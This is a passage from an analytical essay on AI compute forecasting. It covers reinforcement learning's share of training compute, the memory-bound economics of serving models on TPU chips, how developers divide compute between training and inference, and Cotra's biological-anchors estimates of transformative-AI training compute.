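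The evidence on more recent models is patchy:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | about 1% (all post-training) | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about equal | press reports cited by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | more than pretraining | company disclosure, at second hand |
| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | about 2.2 times the chip-days | Reflection's figures |

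Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10²⁶ FLOP. The Composer figure comes from *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog. It is weak evidence about other developers because Cursor makes a specialised programming model.

How reinforcement learning compares with pretraining depends on whether compute is measured in machine time or arithmetic. Beam's reinforcement learning took four weeks on 10,500 chips, which at full speed would be 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20%, which would give 2.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or between 0.9 and 3.5 times Beam's pretraining. But in their appendix they use 1 to 10%, and at 1% reinforcement learning would be only about a sixth of pretraining. The reports about Grok 4 are similarly ambiguous. If "about equal" refers to machine time, and utilisation was 10% in reinforcement learning and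 25% in pretraining, then reinforcement learning did only 40% as much arithmetic as pretraining.

Some leading developers very likely now use as much machine time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning also accounts for half of their training FLOP, but a forecaster who applies 6ND to the pretraining text alone could underestimate training compute by a factor of two or more.

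### Do longer tasks raise training costs faster than running costs?

Suppose a task takes L tokens, and the model needs K useful rollouts to learn it. Running the model on the task once takes 2NL FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes KL(2/f + 6)N, because the developer has to generate 1/f tokens for each one kept. Dividing the second by the first gives

K × (1/f + 3)

If tasks become ten times longer and nothing else changes, reinforcement learning and running the model on a task both take ten times as much compute, so the ratio between them stays the same. Running compute per token does not change, so training compute rises relative to it. Training compute rises faster than running compute per task only if longer tasks also require more useful rollouts or force the developer to discard more rollouts.

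If longer tasks are harder, training will probably discard more of the tokens it generates. In the earlier table, a fall in the success rate from 10% to 0.1% means each useful token takes about 16 times as much compute. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to keep growing for this reason. K could plausibly also be larger for longer tasks, since one score has to cover more decisions, but none of these training reports measures how K changes with task length.

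Developers can also keep success rates up by starting with easier tasks, giving partial credit where that is safe, or first training the model on text that resembles the task. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on Prime Intellect's next model, describes sorting problems by how often the model solves them and adjusting the mix as it improves. Pretraining also doesn't require more compute when tasks get longer. If reinforcement learning is half of all training compute, making its rollouts ten times longer raises total training compute only 5.5-fold, while the compute needed to run the model on each task rises tenfold.

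Longer tasks therefore raise training compute faster than running compute per token, by arithmetic alone. The evidence that they also raise training compute faster than running compute per task is much weaker. It consists of the expected fall in success rates, Ord's reading of a few charts, and AlphaStar, which learned under very different conditions. A better test would be to train one model to the same success rate on tasks of different lengths and count the rollouts needed.

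## Can the same machines do both, and how do developers divide them?

The same chips can train a model and run it, but they usually perform far fewer FLOP per second when generating text than when training. Equal amounts of arithmetic can therefore require very different amounts of machine time and money. At OpenAI and Anthropic, research and training account for about half to three quarters of compute spending, and running models for users accounts for most of the rest. Final training runs are a small part of research and training spending, so a forecaster who assumes that most of the hardware goes into the largest run will greatly overestimate how much compute that run uses.

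### Why generating text leaves chips waiting

A chip must fetch a parameter from memory before it can do arithmetic with it. Google's TPU 8i, which is designed for running models, can do 1.01 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and read 8,601 gigabytes a second from its main memory (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). A model with 70 billion 4-bit parameters takes up 35 gigabytes, so the chip needs 4.1 milliseconds to read it once. If the chip served only one user, it would have to read the whole model for each token, but the arithmetic for that token, 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, would take only 0.014 milliseconds. It would produce about 245 tokens a second and spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

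The usual remedy is to generate the next token for many conversations at once, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them after fetching it once. Extra conversations cost almost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For N parameters of half a byte each and B conversations, that happens when

2NB / (1.01 × 10¹⁶) = 0.5N / (8.601 × 10¹²)

The number of parameters cancels out, and B is about 294. With 294 conversations, each user still gets about 245 tokens a second, and the chip produces 72,000 a second in total. Beyond 294, arithmetic limits the chip's speed, and every user waits longer. The TPU 8t, which Google designed for training, does arithmetic faster and has less memory bandwidth, so its threshold is about 483.

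Training passes these thresholds easily because the text already exists and the chips can process all its tokens together. Beam's batches of about 50 million tokens, split across 6,144 chips, gave each chip roughly 8,200 tokens per update. Reading a user's prompt works the same way. At full speed, the TPU 8i would need about 0.14 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt but at least 41 seconds to write 10,000 tokens, though both take the same number of parameter operations.

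Training speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic and exchange data. Each chip calculates gradients from its own part of the batch, and the chips have to combine these gradients before the next update. A large model is also split across many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another throughout the forward and backward passes.

### Long conversations

The threshold of 294 leaves out the key-value cache, which the chip also has to read. Attention needs numbers from every earlier token, so the software stores two lists of numbers per token in each layer, the key and the value, instead of recalculating them at each step. The cache grows with every token, and each conversation has its own, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the reading per conversation as it does for parameters.

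Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each layer. The cache then takes up about 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of main memory, and the parameters take 35 of them, which leaves room for 154 such conversations. If the chip reads everything at full speed, the results are:

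| Length of each conversation | Conversations at once | Tokens generated per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short (cache ignored) | 294 | 72,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 tokens | 154 | 4,600 | 6% |
| 100,000 tokens | 15 | 460 | 0.6% |

(Utilisation here counts only arithmetic on the parameters. Attention would roughly double the figure in the last row for a model with a width of 8,192.)

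Lengthening a conversation from very short to 100,000 tokens therefore doubles the FLOP per token and multiplies the machine time per token by more than 150. In this example, memory limits the speed at any batch size once conversations exceed about 730 tokens, because reading one conversation's cache then takes longer than doing its arithmetic. A developer can reduce this reading time with a design that stores fewer numbers per token, or one without a growing cache, such as xLSTM.

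Google put more memory on the chip itself, where access is much faster. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". In the example above, 384 megabytes would hold the cache for only about 2,300 tokens, so for long conversations the claim can hold only if many chips share the work. A group of 1,024 chips has 393 gigabytes of this memory, enough for 2.4 million tokens of cache.

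### Mixture-of-experts models

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the alternative blocks of parameters are called experts. Its FLOP per token depend on its 23.4 billion active parameters, but the chips have to hold all 501.3 billion, because computing the next token may require any of them. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 251 gigabytes. They alone would nearly fill the memory of a TPU 8i and would not fit in the 216 gigabytes of a TPU 8t.

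A chip serving one conversation needs to read only the active parameters, so generation is fast, but serving many conversations means reading more experts because different tokens use different ones. Most of Beam's layers use 8 of 256 experts for each token, so if the choices were random, 100 conversations would together use about 96% of the experts in a layer. The chip would then read nearly the whole model at each step but use less than a twentieth of it in the arithmetic for each token. The batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading rises from 294 to about 6,300.

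No single chip could hold the caches of 6,300 long conversations. Developers therefore spread the experts over many chips, and each chip receives the tokens that need its experts. Any chip may have to send a token to any other, so the delay between distant chips matters. Earlier TPUs are connected in a grid that wraps around at the edges. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Gupta and Mugazambi say the new layout for the TPU 8i cuts this to seven.

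Beam needs about a third as many FLOP per token as a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, but about seven times as much memory. Whether it is cheaper to run depends on how many people use it at once. A company with millions of users can fill very large batches, while someone who runs one copy for one task pays for memory that mostly sits idle.

### Utilisation in practice

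Developers publish measured utilisation for training, which ranged from 18 to 43% in the runs already described. Google's 97% target for the TPU 8t instead refers to "goodput", the share of time in which the cluster does productive work. Beam's comparable figure was 77%, while its chips averaged 18% of their peak arithmetic.

Comparable figures for serving are scarce, and estimates rely on assumptions. Even for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generation, Denain and Wu use two different ranges, which suggests how little information is available outside the companies. The calculations above also suggest that a single number can't describe serving, because the same chip could be at 100% with very short conversations and below 1% with long ones.

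This uncertainty also affects the price of computation. If a developer's chips average 30% utilization in training and 5% in serving, an hour of rental buys six times as many FLOP in training. A developer that splits its budget equally between the two would then do about 86% of its FLOP in training.

### How far have the chips separated?

Google designed the TPU 8t and 8i as separate chips for training and running models. According to Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026), Google had already tried different variants in its fifth generation, then mostly returned to a single design for the next two.

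| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (running) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest directly linked group | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |

On paper, the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for serving, differ less than their names suggest. With the 10,000-token conversations from the earlier example, a TPU 8t would generate about 72% as many tokens per second as a TPU 8i. In training, a TPU 8i would have 80% of the peak arithmetic of a TPU 8t. The chips' networks differ more, and these figures don't account for how well each network suits the job. Google reports that the 8t offers up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of the previous generation, and the 8i up to 1.8 times the serving performance per dollar. Because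 these figures don't compare the two chips with each other, they don't show what a developer would lose by serving on the 8t or training on the 8i.

Vahdat writes that both chips "can run various workloads". Google also recommends the TPU 8i for post-training, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating rollouts. A count of "training chips" and "inference chips" would therefore count some training as inference.

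Developers can switch a training cluster to serving fairly easily, because serving needs much smaller groups of chips. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The owner can divide the cluster into hundreds of groups that hardly need to communicate with each other. Switching from serving to training is harder, because serving machines spread across many small sites may have enough total computing power for a training run but lack fast links between them.

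Anthropic's practice is the best evidence that developers share machines between training and running models. Its October 2026 prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company's own software distributes work across chips from four makers. These include Amazon's Trainium, whose name suggests it is only for training.

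Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cautions that a developer may be unable to move the capacity used for these services to research. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

### Why the two might cost about the same

If developers can move machines between training and serving, they have to decide how to divide them. Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that they should use similar amounts of compute for each. He starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as running it on 30 trillion, so a year of serving and one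 training run took about the same amount of compute, which looked like a coincidence.

Erdil's explanation is that developers can exchange one kind of compute for the other, for example by overtraining. Suppose that increasing training compute by β orders of magnitude lets a developer cut running compute by α orders of magnitude with no loss of performance. Let T and I be the training and running compute of the cheapest combination. For any t, the combination of 10^(−βt) × T and 10^(αt) × I performs equally well, and its total is

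10^(−βt) × T + 10^(αt) × I

Because T and I are already the cheapest pair, this total has its minimum at t = 0, where its slope must be zero. The slope there is proportional to αI − βT, so αI = βT, and training's share of the total is

T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

At an even exchange rate, α and β are equal and each side gets half. In Erdil's worked example, one order of magnitude of training buys two of running, and the developer has 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10²³ FLOP) to divide:

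- Starting from 150 for each, the developer raises training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189, and can cut running compute by 0.2, to 95. The total falls to about 283, so the equal split was wasteful.
- Starting from 200 for training and 100 for running, the same move gives 252 and 63, a total of 315. The opposite move gives 159 and 158, or about 317. Neither saves anything, so this split, two thirds to training, is the cheapest.

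In this example, 1% more training compute saves 2% of running compute. The trade reduces total compute as long as 2% of running compute is more than 1% of training compute, which is true until training uses twice as much compute as running. For the best amounts of training and running compute to differ tenfold, increasing training compute by one order of magnitude would have to save either ten orders of magnitude of running compute or only a tenth of one. The exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson collected are far less lopsided than that.

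The proof also applies to spending. If training and running a model have different prices per FLOP, the amounts spent on each replace T and I, and α / (α + β) becomes training's share of spending. Because generation uses chips inefficiently, a developer who follows the rule and splits its budget equally may do several times as many FLOP in training as in running the model.

The exchange rate only needs to hold for small changes around the developer's actual choice, not over many orders of magnitude. But some exchange has to be possible there. Epoch AI says the result is most likely to fail where none is, because a developer that has run out of ways to reduce the compute its model needs to run could still use most of its compute running it. Long conversations may make developers run out of ways sooner. In the 10,000-token example, the parameters make up only 12% of what the chip reads, so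 a smaller model would save little machine time unless its cache were smaller too.

Erdil also assumes that developers can foresee demand and that compute costs the same whenever they buy it. Both assumptions fail in practice. Chips get cheaper between the time a model is trained and the time customers use it. If demand turns out ten times higher than expected, the developer can't go back and overtrain the model it has already released.

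### What developers spend

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure, which brings research and training together to $5 billion. The reported numbers come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. They also appear to leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

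In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Leaked accounts give some support for this. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes serving customers, was $7.5 billion that year, as Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. That is 46% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. (Cost of revenue can include items other than compute and may exclude the cost of running free accounts, so the agreement is only rough.)

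Anthropic's prospectus reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* also reports the $8.95 billion total. Serving customers accounted for at most $2.38 billion of it. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took up to another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

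| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at least 1.05 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 2.0 |

All of these ratios are between one third and three, which is consistent with Erdil's argument. But this is a weak test. Erdil's T is the compute used to make a particular model better or cheaper to run, while most of the spending in the second column goes to experiments and other research. If only final training runs count, OpenAI's 2024 figure drops to $0.48 billion, about a quarter of what it spent on serving. That is still within a factor of ten, so the prediction holds under either definition, even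 though training spending is higher than serving spending under one and far lower under the other.

The narrower definition fits what is known about overtraining. For a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size, cutting running compute by another 1% takes about 4% more training compute. Erdil's rule then implies that the training run should use a quarter as much compute as serving. Developers have been making models smaller than the compute-optimal size, so that ratio is plausible. But the $0.48 billion covers several models, some of which served customers mainly in the following year.

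Anthropic's figures also show that a developer's actual division of compute can differ greatly from its planned one. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold, but the share of its compute spending spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. The company says demand exceeded the compute it had, and Tom's Hardware suggests the shortage held serving costs down. Anthropic links its results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. The split in any half-year therefore depends partly on earlier forecasts of demand and on how much research investors will fund.

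None of these categories separates training from running in the technical sense. Anthropic's research spending includes its employees' use of Claude, and reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data both require a model to generate text. If half of the machine time in Anthropic's research budget went to generating text, running models would take about two thirds of all its machine time, even though serving users accounts for only a third of the spending. Nobody outside the company seems to know the actual share of research machine time that goes to generating text.

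### From total hardware to the largest training run

Some forecasts start from the world's stock of AI chips and work down to the largest training run. The observed shares show how much disappears on the way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. Using OpenAI as the example:

- Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing three months for installation, about 16 million were in operation.
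- OpenAI used about 1.74 million of these.
- If half went to research and training, as in 2025 overall, that leaves 870,000.
- If 9.6% of that went to final training runs, as in 2024, the final runs took the equivalent of about 84,000 chips working all year.

At 30% utilisation, 84,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The world's whole operating stock would perform about 190 times as much. The estimate for the 84,000 chips is rough because the last share is two years old and measures spending, and because the total covers several models. If OpenAI put all 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP into one 100-day run, it would occupy about 306,000 chips, or 18% of OpenAI's fleet.

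Because the same machines can serve and train, OpenAI could in principle stop serving customers and running experiments, and use its entire fleet to train one model for 100 days. At the same utilisation, that would provide about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between five and six times as much, but the links between its sites would have to be fast enough for them to work on the same model. Forecasts of what is possible in an emergency should start from the fleet and those links. The observed shares are a better guide to what developers normally do.

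The shares also change, so the largest training run may not grow at the same rate as the hardware. For example, OpenAI's spending on research compute was set to rise in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Over longer periods, the growth of the largest run also depends on the leading developers' share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five leading developers probably used less than half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and other uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

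OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the stock and quadrupled their computing power each year while the stock kept tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. During those five years, a forecast that assumes the largest training run grows in proportion to the world's stock would be too low, provided the developers kept dividing their machines between training and running models as before. After that, there would be little left for them to take over, and their growth would have to slow to that of chip production unless production sped up.

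## How do forecasts get from the cost of running a capable system to the cost of training it?

A compute forecast compares the training compute developers can afford with the training compute a system would need. Nobody can observe how much a system will need before it exists, so forecasters have tried to derive it from running compute, using the human brain as a rough guide. The best-known method assumes that a model that takes more compute to run also has more parameters and needs more examples to learn from. Under that assumption, a tenfold error in running compute becomes a 60- to 100-fold error in training compute. The estimate depends even more on how long a model must run to learn from one example. Nobody has measured this for advanced systems, and plausible values change the estimate by about seven orders of magnitude.

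### Forecasts that counted only running

Epoch AI traces the method to I. J. Good in 1966 and Hans Moravec in 1998, who compared computers with the brain and expected large advances in AI once machines were fast enough. To estimate the brain's speed, forecasters can start from its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ firings a second, which a forecaster can convert into FLOP/s by assuming a number of operations per firing. Ajeya Cotra, who drew on Carlsmith's work, used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain.

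One Nvidia H100 has about that peak speed. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the H100's price as roughly $30,000. If speed were the only requirement, anyone with $30,000 could already run a system as capable as a person.

But the chip also needs parameters that make it behave intelligently, which training has to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Moravec for ignoring this phase, according to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of a 2022 essay on the debate. Cotra's estimates for training a brain-sized model start at around 10³¹ FLOP, which would take one H100 about 300 million years at full speed.

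### Cotra's formula

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) adds the missing step. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Its main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the running compute per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.
- P is the number of parameters.
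- K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. K and α describe how this number grows with model size, and Cotra uses 1,700 and 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.

Multiplying the number of data points by H gives the model's total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the total compute.

Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expects human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then derives the parameter count, P, from F. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, and she expects a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per subjective second. The second range draws on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds.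 Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra settles on about 30 because developers have a reason to keep the number of parameters low. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

With one data point per subjective second, the calculation runs as follows:

- (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹.
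- Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.
- Multiplying by 10¹⁶ FLOP gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or roughly 10³¹.

The formula has no separate factor of three for the backward pass. Unless K already allows for it, the estimate is about half an order of magnitude too low, which is a small error for this method.

Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives nearly the same answer, 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP to train a language model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The agreement is partly luck, since the rule implies about nine times as many tokens as Cotra has data points, but less than a fifth as much arithmetic per token as Cotra uses per data point. Still, the agreement suggests that 10³¹ FLOP is a reasonable estimate for a model of this size that learns something from every word.

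### How long is one data point?

Epoch AI describes the effective horizon length as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. If the task is to predict the next token, this takes one token. If the task is to answer true-or-false questions about a sentence, it takes the whole sentence. If the task is to run a company well, the result of a decision may not be clear for years.

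Cotra, for example, estimates the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes that the model has about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and that one data point is an hour of play. The formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. At 3,600 seconds each, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she prices at $200 million. With a horizon of one second instead of an hour, training would cost about $65,000.

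For a transformative model, Cotra considers horizons from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years and divides them into three ranges:

| Horizon | Range | Midpoint | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
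| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

Cotra's medians come from full probability distributions, so they can differ from what the formula gives for central values. The gap is largest in the first row, where her median of 10³¹ corresponds to a horizon of about one second, the bottom of the range. Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² for that row.

Cotra's argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and gradient descent is far less efficient. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra doubts that researchers will design a much better learning method by hand. She thinks training would more likely have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning. But testing whether a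 change has made a model a better learner requires letting it learn something, which could take months. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years.

She also gives reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, so training doesn't have to wait for the results. Developers can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Skills learned over minutes may carry over to longer tasks. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

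Most training would mix several horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points last a subjective year and the rest last a second, the average is about 3.7 days. In one of Cotra's models, a share q of the data points has a one-second horizon, the same share of the remainder has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if q is 0.2. Nobody knows what q would be for a transformative model, or whether the mixture would follow this pattern.

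### How an error in running compute grows

Because Cotra calculates P from F, an error in F affects training compute both directly and through P. If the true value of F is ten times her estimate, P is also ten times larger, the number of data points is 10^0.8, or 6.3, times larger, and training compute is 63 times larger. Under Chinchilla's rule, data grows in proportion to parameters, so the exponent α is 1 and training compute is 100 times larger.

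The 2022 result also raised the estimate itself. Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), wrote that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than the models of the time, they need ten times more training compute than Cotra estimated. Her central model is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the same reasoning gives a factor of only about four for that size.

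How many years such errors shift a forecast depends on how fast compute grows. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures for recent growth. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, and effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, has grown 10.7-fold a year.

| Error | Effect on training compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
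|---|---|---|---|
| F wrong by 10, P unaffected | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| F wrong by 10, α = 0.8 | 63 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| F wrong by 10, α = 1 | 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| H wrong by 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Estimates of this kind are likely to be off by more than a factor of ten. Cotra allowed for about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction when she compared a transformative model with the brain. With α at 0.8, a thousandfold error in F changes training compute by a factor of about 250,000. That is equivalent to nearly ten years of growth at the slower rate and about five at the faster one.

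### Anchors that skip the step

Cotra has three other anchors, and none of them lets an error in running compute grow in this way.

The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes about as much compute as a brain uses while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because models need far more experience than people do; GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She then lowers the probability that small amounts of compute would be enough, and rules out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, since companies could already afford such runs and none had produced a transformative model. The resulting median is about 10²⁸ FLOP. The calculation doesn't use the model's size, so a tenfold error in the brain's speed leads to about a tenfold error in training compute.

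The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the typical one resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10,000 FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total hardly depends on the speed of the human brain. Cotra estimates a roughly 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough for training with the methods of 2020.

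The genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ but sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, and uses a horizon of several years. Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design a network with so few parameters relative to the compute needed to run it. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of the training has to be long-horizon.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight | Effect of a tenfold error in running compute |
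|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | about 10 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | about 60 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | about 60 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | about 60 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | almost none |

(The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.) The anchors that multiply the error have nearly two thirds of the weight. The others don't multiply it, but only because they rest on a different assumption about how efficiently a machine could learn, and that assumption differs by 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

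### Can anyone measure the horizon?

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and critics doubt that it is defined well enough to forecast with. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) provide the best experimental support for it in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to label handwritten digits, rewarding each correct answer immediately. They then made the task artificially harder by having the training method also credit each reward to earlier answers, which adds noise. They could set the horizon h anywhere from 1 to 256 steps by changing how far back the credit went.

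Their theory predicted that the number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy would follow a straight line, a + bh, where h is the length of the horizon. The results fitted this fairly well except at short horizons and for the larger networks. When h is large, a hardly matters and doubling the horizon doubles the training, as Cotra assumed, but when h is small, doubling it less than doubles the training. However, each digit in the experiment was independent of the one before, so the network never had to explore or plan, and long tasks in the real world require both.

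The same researchers found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digits with a horizon of 1. A difference in horizon could explain this, but so could other differences between the tasks.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length is too hard to measure to be useful for predicting training compute. It can be measured by fitting scaling laws for the task, but only a few organisations can do this well, and even OpenAI's early measurements for language turned out to be wrong. It can also be estimated from how long the feedback takes, but this probably gives horizons that are too long, because someone who learns to run a company also learns from many things that happen within a day. The researcher would keep Cotra's wide range but lean towards its shorter end.

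That seems right to me, given how developers train models today. Suppose a model learns from 20 trillion tokens of text, one token at a time, and then from a billion reinforcement learning rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. The rollouts contain a third of all the tokens, yet the average horizon is only 1.5 tokens, because the text provides so many more data points. A model trained like this might still be unable to do what Cotra had in mind, but developers have made a lot of progress with short average horizons.

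Forecasts for reinforcement learning also have a short record. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) write that the field still has no guiding principle for predictable scaling. Their scaling laws for two video games gave accurate predictions for training runs up to 100 times larger. By comparison, Cotra's long-horizon estimate is about 10¹⁵ times AlphaStar's training compute.

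### Is the brain a good guide to a different design?

A brain and a neural network on a chip may need very different amounts of computation for the same ability. Cotra uses a tenfold adjustment and a wide error range to try to account for this. As a rough check, she considered what her estimates implied about the models of 2020. They should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong.

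The check looks worse now, because INTELLECT-2 does well on the AIME mathematics competition while using roughly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second at human reading speed (about five tokens a second). That is about a third of Cotra's figure for a mouse brain. Mice can do things that INTELLECT-2 can't, and Cotra's estimate concerns a transformative model, not one that solves competition problems. But if AI models gain abilities in such a different order from animals, the brain's computing speed is weak evidence about how much running compute a particular ability needs.

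Epoch AI has tried to avoid relying on the brain in its Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws for neural networks to bound the compute needed to train a transformative model. This removes F and P from the argument, but a forecaster still has to decide how low a model's error must be for it to count as transformative.

### What about the training environment?

Cotra's formula doesn't include the compute needed to run the environment for a model that learns by acting. This omission doesn't matter for text, because the text already exists, and Cotra expects simulated worlds to take much less compute than the model.

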